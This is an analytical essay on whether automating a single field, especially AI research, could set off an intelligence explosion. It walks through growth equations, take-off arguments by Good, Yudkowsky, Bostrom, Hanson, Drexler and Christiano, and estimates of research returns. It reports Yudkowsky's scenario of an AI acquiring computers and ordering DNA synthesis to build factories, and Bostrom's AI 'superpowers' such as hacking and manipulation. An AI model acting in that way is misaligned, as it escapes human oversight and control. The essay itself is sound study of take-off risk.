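# Whether automating a single field could trigger an intelligence explosion

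## What an intelligence explosion is and what automating one field means

An intelligence explosion is a rise in AI capability that keeps accelerating because AI does the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965 to describe what would follow from a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they do so in general. This raises the question of whether automating a single field could be enough to trigger an explosion. For example, if AI did all of mathematics tomorrow, from choosing the problems to checking the proofs, would AI itself start improving faster and faster?

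Domain-specific automation means AI takes over most or all of the work in one field while other fields still depend on people. The effect on AI depends a good deal on the field. AI research improves AI directly. Chip design leads to faster processors for AI to run on, but only after a factory makes them. Mathematics produces theorems, a few of which might help people build better AI.

### A loop and a loop that accelerates

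Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. It applies whether the gains fizzle out, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or explode. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems now help write the code for their successors.

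So the existence of a feedback loop is little evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. As Chan and colleagues note, engineers have long used computers to design better chips, which then run better design tools. This loop has operated for decades without causing runaway progress in chips.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, as a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates. The model starts with a fixed stock of computers that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. Now suppose that ideas quickly get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three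 months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

If the second doubling takes only three papers instead of six, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In both versions, AI does all the research and the research gets harder. Doublings speed up if each one takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if it takes more than twice as much.

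### The basic equation

Most models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from the economics of innovation, which Ord traces to a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The rate at which a technology's level (A) rises equals research effort (E) raised to the power lambda (λ), times A raised to the power one minus beta (β). Lambda measures crowding. If it is below one, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Beta measures how fast good ideas run out, or "fishing out". At a beta of one, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the current level. At a higher beta, even the absolute amount shrinks.

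When people do the research, E depends on how many are hired. With a fixed team, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last one, so progress always slows. When AI does the research, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues treat E as proportional to A. This is fairly natural for gains in efficiency, but for gains in ability they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Ord says that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and does not model an actual intelligence explosion.

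Putting A in the place of E gives growth at the rate A^(1+λ−β). Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and everything turns on which of the two powers is larger. Their ratio, λ/β, is the returns to research, r. It has a plain meaning, which Eth and Davidson use as their definition: r is the number of times the technology's level doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. Above one, progress accelerates. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, a different number that passes one at exactly the same point.)

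Three cases show how much depends on beta. In each, lambda is one, AI does all of the research, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | about 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 3.3 years |

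At a beta of two, each doubling would take a human team of fixed size four times as long as the last, and the loop cuts that to twice as long. This is only enough for the technology to improve by the same amount every year. At a beta of one, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so every doubling takes equally long. At a beta of one half, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, all of them together take 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, by which time the formula gives an infinite level of technology.

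These betas are illustrative. Most published estimates of r for AI software are above one, with wide error ranges. The equation itself also warrants caution because, as Chan and colleagues mention, economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table's last row.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below one. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r at 0.7 in which AI has just taken over all AI research and the first doubling of software takes one month. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, with the next four taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. The same gain would have taken two and a half years at the six-month doubling time they estimated for software in early 2025.

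Whether to call such a burst an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of definition. Chan and colleagues define one by its speed, as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reserve "explosive" for growth that is faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The thirtyfold burst arguably meets the definition by speed and clearly fails the one by growth rate. The stricter test is the more useful one for a single field, because almost any large piece of automation gives a one-off push. (The literature is also less varied than the number of papers suggests: Tom Davidson is a co-author of all three of these works.)

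### Why no real process reaches infinity

If the last row of the table is taken literally, the twentieth doubling lasts about 12 hours and the fortieth about 43 seconds. Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes a real process would follow such a curve to its end. People who use these models expect them to fit for a while, possibly through an enormous gain in capability, and then stop fitting.

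One reason for the failure is that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below one, although nobody knows how much AI progress is possible before that. Ord adds that an explosion could stall well short of the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics permits, the best possible neural network may waste much of its computing power, and the data to train some skills may not exist.

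The other reason is that each trip round the feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the "generation time". He shows that this matters more than the size of each improvement. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, whether a month or a second, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the single steps become. Training a leading AI model can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and in the worked case the fifth doubling already takes only three months. Some improvements, such as changes to the software that lets a model use tools, need no new training run, but Ord expects these to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

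Chip design is the neatest example. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a future in which AI does the labour behind faster chips, and each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the AI engineers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the whole series adds up to four years. But faster chips have needed more and more research labour and capital, so the doubling time would not keep halving. There are also practical limits to how quickly a new generation of chips can go into production.

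A minimum generation time prevents AI capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth can still accelerate. Ord thinks it quite plausible that capability would first grow exponentially at the pace human researchers set, and that the growth rate would then rise as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some ceiling. On this picture, the explosion itself is the middle phase, while the generation time is still shrinking.

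### What decides the matter for a single field

So far, the equation has used A for both the thing that research improves and the thing that does the research. This works for AI research but not for mathematics, where research adds to mathematical knowledge and AI does the work. Automating mathematics creates a feedback loop only if better AI produces more mathematics and more mathematics produces better AI, so the model needs two quantities besides r.

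The automated share, f, is the fraction of the field's tasks that AI performs. The relevance to AI, w, is the percentage by which AI improves when the field's knowledge grows by one per cent. Some papers write it as sigma. For a single field, r is the number of times the field's knowledge doubles when cumulative research effort in the field doubles.

Under the simple assumption that a one per cent improvement in AI raises the field's research effort by f per cent, and ignoring everything else that improves AI, f, w and r multiply. The basic equation then gives a loop whenever f and w are both above zero, but the loop accelerates only when f × w × r is greater than one.

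w is one for AI research, more or less by definition, so under full automation the condition is again that r must exceed one. The condition is harder to meet for mathematics. Even if AI did all of the mathematics, so that f was one, and r was as high as two, the loop would accelerate only if w were above one half. That means ten per cent more mathematical knowledge would have to make AI about five per cent better. If w were 0.05, r would have to exceed 20. A field could therefore be fully automated and still speed up AI progress so little that hardly anyone would notice. Several fields that fall short alone might still pass the threshold together if each speeds up the others, which is the case Davidson and colleagues model.

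Ord argues that a measure of AI's ability in one domain could even shoot towards infinity while a broader measure covering many domains did not. The date of the supposed singularity would then just be the date by which AI had effectively solved that domain's problems. He takes this possibility seriously because much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Mathematics is among the most checkable kinds of work because it has proofs.

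The fourth consideration is bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a slow task or slow-growing input that limits overall progress, however fast everything else improves. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research: computing power for experiments, data for training, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Multiplying f, w and r leaves bottlenecks out, because it is valid only if plenty of fast AI work can make up for slow work elsewhere, and often it can't. If people's part of a project takes a tenth of the time and every result has to wait for it, the project can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

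The bottleneck can also be outside the automated field. New chip designs are of no use until factories can make the chips. If AI had automated only mathematics, people would still have to identify which new theorems were relevant to AI, turn those into working methods and test the methods on real models.

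## How take-off arguments treat gains confined to one field

The idea of an intelligence explosion is decades older than the equations researchers now use to model it. The early arguments are about take-off, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and most start with a machine that has general intelligence. Few cover a machine with only one great skill. But each argument relies on particular skills at particular steps, so readers can usually work out what it implies for a single field.

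### Good's premise is broader than his argument

In one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argues that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, not on whether it can also practise law or write poetry. A machine that outdid people only at designing machines would therefore seem to start the same chain of improvements.

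Good's broad premise is a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It is less clear whether a machine that surpasses them only at designing machines would start an intelligence explosion. Designing a better AI system may take mathematics, programming, a sense of which experiments are worth running and the judgement to notice when a result is wrong. Good's machine has all of these abilities by assumption, but an argument from the narrow premise has to show that they come with skill at design or that the machine can manage without them. Good also doesn't say what the better machines are better at. If a narrow designer builds only better narrow designers, people fall far behind only at designing machines.

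An earlier version of the argument has the same gap. Good (1962) imagines building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matches a human baby, and then a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The machine gets a general education before it learns how it works, so here too the special skill is added to general intelligence.

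### Yudkowsky on how little might be enough

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a leading advocate of the view that take-off would be very fast. His main evidence on this point is natural selection, which produced human intelligence even though it has no foresight and could never write a computer science paper. So a process can build something highly intelligent while lacking most of what we mean by intelligence. He says an AI might be very good at computer science and still be poor at charming people.

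Yudkowsky tries to bound how much skill an AI would need to set off an intelligence explosion. His upper bound is an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster than a person and in many parallel copies. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, neither could people. His lower bound is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, which does not set off an explosion when engineers run it on itself. His median guess is somewhere between the two, and he admits that it rests mostly on ignorance. He also allows that an AI might contribute little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people, just as mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice.

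The most important quantity in his account is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve AI. He compares this to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one.

The speed of the return matters as well as its size. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, in 1942, had a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of them were released with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

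A gain outside AI research usually speeds up AI progress only after a delay. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI first improves its own software and acquires more computers. When these quick gains run out, it works out how to predict the structure of proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which then make much faster processors. Protein science therefore contributes to AI progress only through manufacturing. Specialised AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, and nothing like this has followed, but those systems could not take the later steps, which the AI in the scenario also has to carry out.

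Yudkowsky expects the quick route to come first because small gains compound when they are reinvested often. An investment that multiplies ability by 1.001 every hour, with each gain reinvested, yields more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a chip factory that yields a hundredfold over the same period. The comparison holds only while the hourly gains continue, and he accepts that improvements to code eventually reach a limit. On this account, a field whose results take years to reach AI could add to an explosion already under way but would be unlikely to start one.

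### Bostrom's rate equation and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Under this formula, an intelligence explosion occurs if optimisation power rises quickly while recalcitrance stays low or falls.

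Bostrom expects O to rise quickly after what he calls the crossover. This is the point, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, when much of the optimisation power comes from the AI itself. In his worked example, a team of constant size doubles the system's capability every 18 months. For that to happen, R must fall in proportion as I rises. Now let the AI add its own effort, equal to the team's at the start and growing with its intelligence. Setting I at one to begin with, growth becomes:

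dI/dt = c × I × (1 + I)

Here c is the growth rate the team would achieve alone. Intelligence in the model now doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) quotes these figures to show how much the model assumes.

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a fixed team can deliver the same percentage gain every year forever. This sets beta in the basic equation to zero, which is more generous than any of the three cases in the earlier table. Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's model, corrected for this history,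 would not give even exponential growth.

This conclusion is too strong for chips alone. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 amounts to about 21 doublings, during which effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first figure by the second puts r for chips at roughly five, well above one. The history rules out Bostrom's particular curve but doesn't show that a feedback loop through chip research would die out.

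Thorstad has a better objection to the inference from better chips to greater intelligence. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew at best linearly. This partly reflects the choice of scale, since each equal gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Even so, anyone who claims that gains in a field feed back strongly into AI has to name the measure on which AI improves, and the strength of the feedback may depend heavily on that choice.

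Bostrom also comes closer than Good to saying that one skill would be enough. He lists several cognitive "superpowers", including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and what he calls intelligence amplification, and argues that an AI with the last of these could use it to acquire the rest. For example, an AI that was very good at improving AI but very bad at strategy could give itself better strategic skills. This argument applies specifically to AI research, because a superhuman hacker or chip designer has no comparable way to gain the missing skills, except by making AI research easier for someone else.

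Another passage in the book seems to go further. In *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom holds that strong skills in only a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to eventually colonise much of the universe, if the agent is patient, careful about risks to its survival and free of opponents. With unlimited time and no opposition, such an agent could achieve a lot with modest abilities, so this threshold for colonisation has little bearing on whether progress would accelerate.

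### Hanson, Drexler and Christiano on many pieces and gradual steps

Yudkowsky claimed that AI would at some point make a fast, local leap, and the economist Robin Hanson argued against him. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as meaning that within weeks or hours, one AI would become far smarter than anything else around. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records their debates on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011.

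Hanson thinks broad ability comes from a very large number of separate pieces, including knowledge of many domains and many specialised components, and that no single builder makes more than a few of them. Improving one piece makes the whole system a little better, but the other pieces soon limit the gain. The builder also earns more by selling the improvement to everyone than by keeping it. He therefore expects an advance in one field to raise the general level of ability without putting its owner far ahead of the rest of the world.

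Hanson's argument is plausible for ordinary software. Programmers have had simple tools with superhuman performance for decades, such as methods for sorting lists, but they still solve most real problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and their effort goes into managing the combination. Hanson rejects the idea that one small system could outgrow everything else, but he accepts that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's. Yudkowsky cites an early Hanson forecast in which the world economy takes between a month and a year to double.

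*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also starts from many pieces but arrives at an intelligence explosion. The engineer K. Eric Drexler treats AI systems as providers of services, each of which performs a task such as translation. Developing a new AI service is also a set of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over too. As it does, AI technology improves faster and faster, although no single system rewrites itself. Drexler calls the automation of research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he thinks diverse, specialised tools can automate it. People could guide and monitor the process from outside its central loop.

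Drexler therefore drops the requirement that any one machine have general intelligence, but he still requires broad automation of AI development. A single excellent service, such as one that lays out circuits on a chip, speeds up only one task. Improvement becomes recursive only as the services together take over the work of AI development, which means that the automated share (f) of that field has to approach one.

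Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one because it is useful, so progress will already have sped up by the time the great one arrives. He restated this as a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

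Christiano's argument is compatible with an intelligence explosion that begins with the automation of AI research, but it makes one unlikely to arrive without warning in a world where AI had hardly mattered. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the rise of human intelligence, in which later steps took evolution no longer than earlier ones and humans left the other apes far behind. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a sudden jump in that ability may have been a by-product. AI companies, by contrast, constantly aim at useful abilities, so they are likely to find the intermediate steps.

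Thorstad grants that early improvements may come quickly but doubts that they would continue through many orders of magnitude, because ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical resources run short. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, fast enough for a famous 1960 model to project an infinite population by 2026, but its growth slowed. The argument applies even more strongly to a single field, which may have a limited stock of problems worth solving. It is less convincing against a short burst of growth, which could still transform AI before levelling off.

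### AlphaGo Zero, the case both sides claimed

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go starting from random play, without studying any human games. It used a single neural network, while the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating experts, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions.

The program improved by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its network to search ahead through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner. The improved network made later searches stronger, which produced better training data for the network.

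In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of training. DeepMind reported that it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero favoured his view over Hanson's. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it played better as a result. That accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent such rapid gains. One laboratory had also pulled ahead of everyone with a simple design, whereas Hanson's view suggested that it would need components from a market of suppliers. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general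 AI.

Hanson replied that DeepMind had found one more general-purpose tool. Computer scientists had found such tools before, and each had given superhuman results on some tasks without bringing general intelligence much closer. The two men disagreed about whether a few simple tools would ever be enough for a system to handle a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and finding one more tool could hardly settle that.

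Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about speed within a field, since human expertise was no obstacle once a program could generate its own experience. But the program gives almost no support to his case that a gain in one field spreads to others, because its method needs four things that Go has and most work lacks: a complete description of the position, a limited set of legal moves, an exact simulation of what each move does and an undisputed winner. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

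More importantly, AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop produced very fast gains in Go but did not produce better AI. It improved the program's play without changing the learning algorithm its programmers had written. In the earlier model's terms, f was close to one because AI did nearly all the work of finding good moves, but w, the relevance of those moves to AI, was about zero. DeepMind's researchers did learn something about training methods, but they learned it from building the program rather than from the moves it found.

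DeepMind's lead in Go did not last either. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), David Wu of Jane Street released KataGo, an open-source program that by 2020 had cut the computing power needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Most Go players who practise against an AI now use KataGo. An outsider with far fewer resources had caught up, which is much closer to what Hanson would have predicted.

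### Whether skills come as a package

Writers on take-off disagree most deeply about whether skill at one kind of intellectual work brings skill at the others. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals efficiently across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. People can learn chemistry and programming without having evolved a separate faculty for either. If AI is similar, a system able to take over all of AI research would already be good at most other things, so automating a single field would be a brief stage at most.

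The opposing view compares intelligence to a toolbox. A saw and a hammer are each useful for many jobs, but neither can build a wardrobe alone, and a carpenter becomes versatile by owning enough tools. On this view, an AI would likewise become versatile by acquiring many separate abilities, so it could be superhuman in one field and useless in another for a long time.

Thorstad denies that more intelligence reliably brings more skill at design. His example is Alan Turing, many of whose contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but were much worse at designing computers. The example also helps the case that automating a single field could trigger an intelligence explosion, because it suggests that a system could be exceptional at designing AI without being exceptional at everything else.

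Large language models provide some evidence for both sides. A single, fairly simple design learns law, programming and chemistry in the same training run, which suggests that these abilities come as a package. But it learns them from an enormous stock of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought would matter most. The models' abilities are also uneven, and extra training on one skill does not reliably improve the others.

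### Whether one project can outrun the rest

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about whether a leading project could outgrow the combined progress of all the others. Yudkowsky argues that even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead, because other countries can import what it learns. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so early humans did pull away from them.

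AI projects could resemble either case. If they keep their methods secret, or their systems are too different to exchange improvements, only the leader benefits from its gains. Yudkowsky argues that, with high enough returns, a seven-day lead could grow until no rival could catch up. If projects publish, sell or copy one another's improvements, the laggards keep catching up. Yudkowsky leans towards the first outcome, mainly because he expects the returns to be very large. He admits that the faster progress of chess programs after they became open source moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

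For a single field, this second dispute, over runaway projects, matters far less than the dispute over whether skills come in packages. Hanson can be right about runaway projects, and automating one field could still set off an explosion shared by many companies. Sharing may even help, since an advance that everyone can use reaches more of the people and systems that improve AI. But if skills come separately, whether an explosion happens depends almost entirely on which field AI takes over, and both Bostrom and Drexler point to AI research.

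## The view that automating AI research alone is enough

AI research is the only field whose product is AI, so its relevance to AI (w) is one. Researchers who argue that automating a single field could trigger an intelligence explosion usually mean AI research.

Most people who hold this view focus on software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and tools that determine what an AI system can do with a given set of chips. One practical reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a company can use a better AI system to develop its successor almost immediately, while manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. They also think AI may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

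A software intelligence explosion comes from better software alone, without new chips. Ruling out new chips makes the test deliberately hard. In reality, companies would keep buying them, so a loop that can accelerate without new chips would probably accelerate with them too.

### From one automated researcher to millions

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if nobody added any chips after AI became able to do every task in AI research and development, from choosing a question to testing the finished system.

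The research workforce would grow enormously. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

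Chan and colleagues get a similar number by a different method. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

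These figures are based on the assumption that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect improvements in efficiency to reduce this requirement quickly, so they think it would delay the growth of the workforce but not prevent it.

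Eth and Davidson next estimate how fast software would improve with this workforce. Their six-month doubling time for software in early 2025 is a compromise between two measurements. In one, the efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months, which is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. In the other, the cost of running a model of a given ability halves about every 3.6 months, which is probably too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They guess that millions of automated researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

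Progress then speeds up if the returns to research (r) are above one and slows down if they are below one. If r is three and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into 81 days.

AI progress on a fixed set of chips must eventually reach a limit, but Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is just above human level. Humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and probably not the most intelligent possible. They also expect that training the first fully capable AI researcher will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

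*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, assumes room for improvement of between 6 and 16 factors of ten. At the recent pace of roughly a factor of ten a year, this would amount to 6 to 16 years of AI progress. The range is an input to a simulation, and nobody has measured it. The comparison with the brain makes some room for improvement likely, but it provides little evidence about how quickly r would fall along the way.

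### Estimating r from the work of human researchers

No one has yet seen AI do all of AI research, so estimates of r have to rely on data from human research. Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software in some field doubled in efficiency over a period by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled.

Eth and Davidson do a rough version of this calculation for algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median type of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Over several decades, programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of four, although they stress that this number is very shaky.

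More careful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) set out the statistical method in *Estimating Idea Production*. Epoch compared the efficiency of training image-recognition systems with the number of researchers in computer vision. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch applied similar methods to chess programs, linear programming, programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

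In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models and revisited computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured research effort by the number of published papers listed under each subject in the OpenAlex database. Chan and colleagues give Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend well below one.

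Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it took up roughly that share of the research budget. Combined effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an r of about 0.96.

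| Field | Source of the estimate | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Epoch, reported by Eth and Davidson | 3.5 |
| Language models, effort measured by papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Epoch, reported by Eth and Davidson | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | Epoch, reported by Eth and Davidson | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | Epoch, reported by Eth and Davidson | 1.1 |
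| Language models, effort measured by OpenAI's staff and computing | calculated from Ho and Whitfill's figures | 0.96 |
| Computer chess | Epoch, reported by Eth and Davidson | 0.8 |

One of the two estimates for language models is above one and the other is below it, and they differ mainly in how they measure research effort. It's also awkward that chess has the lowest estimate, because its progress is much better measured. Chess programs have ratings that go back many years, while Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models. Eth and Davidson give chess less weight because it is further from the AI systems that matter here. That is reasonable, but it means relying on the fields with worse data.

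Research effort is hard to measure mainly because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a neural network, and this idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. Researchers who count only language papers miss this work, but if they add all vision papers, they include a great deal that has nothing to do with language models. OpenAI's staff numbers are also an incomplete measure, because the company builds on university research too. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic work would raise the estimate of r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies.

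The estimates may also be too high. The number of chips grew rapidly throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent gains from software may have come from the chips. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips might find fewer ideas of this kind.

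Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4. This range allows for improvements that the efficiency figures don't include, such as new capabilities, which they think might double the estimate. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill consider a larger reduction. If only the labour part of research effort can grow, a standard economic formula cuts every estimate to a third, which would put all of their own estimates below 1.

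The studies make an r above one plausible, but they don't establish it. The central estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 deserve little weight because they depend heavily on how researchers are counted and on assumptions about chips.

### Why r alone does not give the speed

Even if we knew r exactly, the length of an explosion would be uncertain, because r is the ratio of lambda to beta in the basic equation, but the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between them.

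Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, and start with software doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress that originally took a year would take about five weeks.

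A lambda of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. This is hard to believe, because they would probably duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic and blame the limited data, which give a better estimate of the ratio than of either number separately. Halving both numbers leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months instead of 17. Even with this slower start, society would have under three years to adapt.

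### The time needed to train each new system

Every improvement in the model also takes effect at once, whereas companies have to train new AI systems, which can take months. A faster research workforce doesn't automatically shorten that training. If each generation of AI could design only a slightly better one, which then took three months to train, progress would be far slower than the equation implies.

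Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements don't require a full training run. Researchers can give a model better tools, improve the instructions it receives or briefly train it further. More importantly, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, and a company can use part of this saving to finish sooner. Suppose training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient. The company could cut the training time to a third, or about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for building a more capable system.

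They add that the length of a training run is partly a commercial choice. Companies train for months today because a longer run produces a better model with the same number of chips. If competitors were releasing much better systems every few weeks, a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would choose shorter runs.

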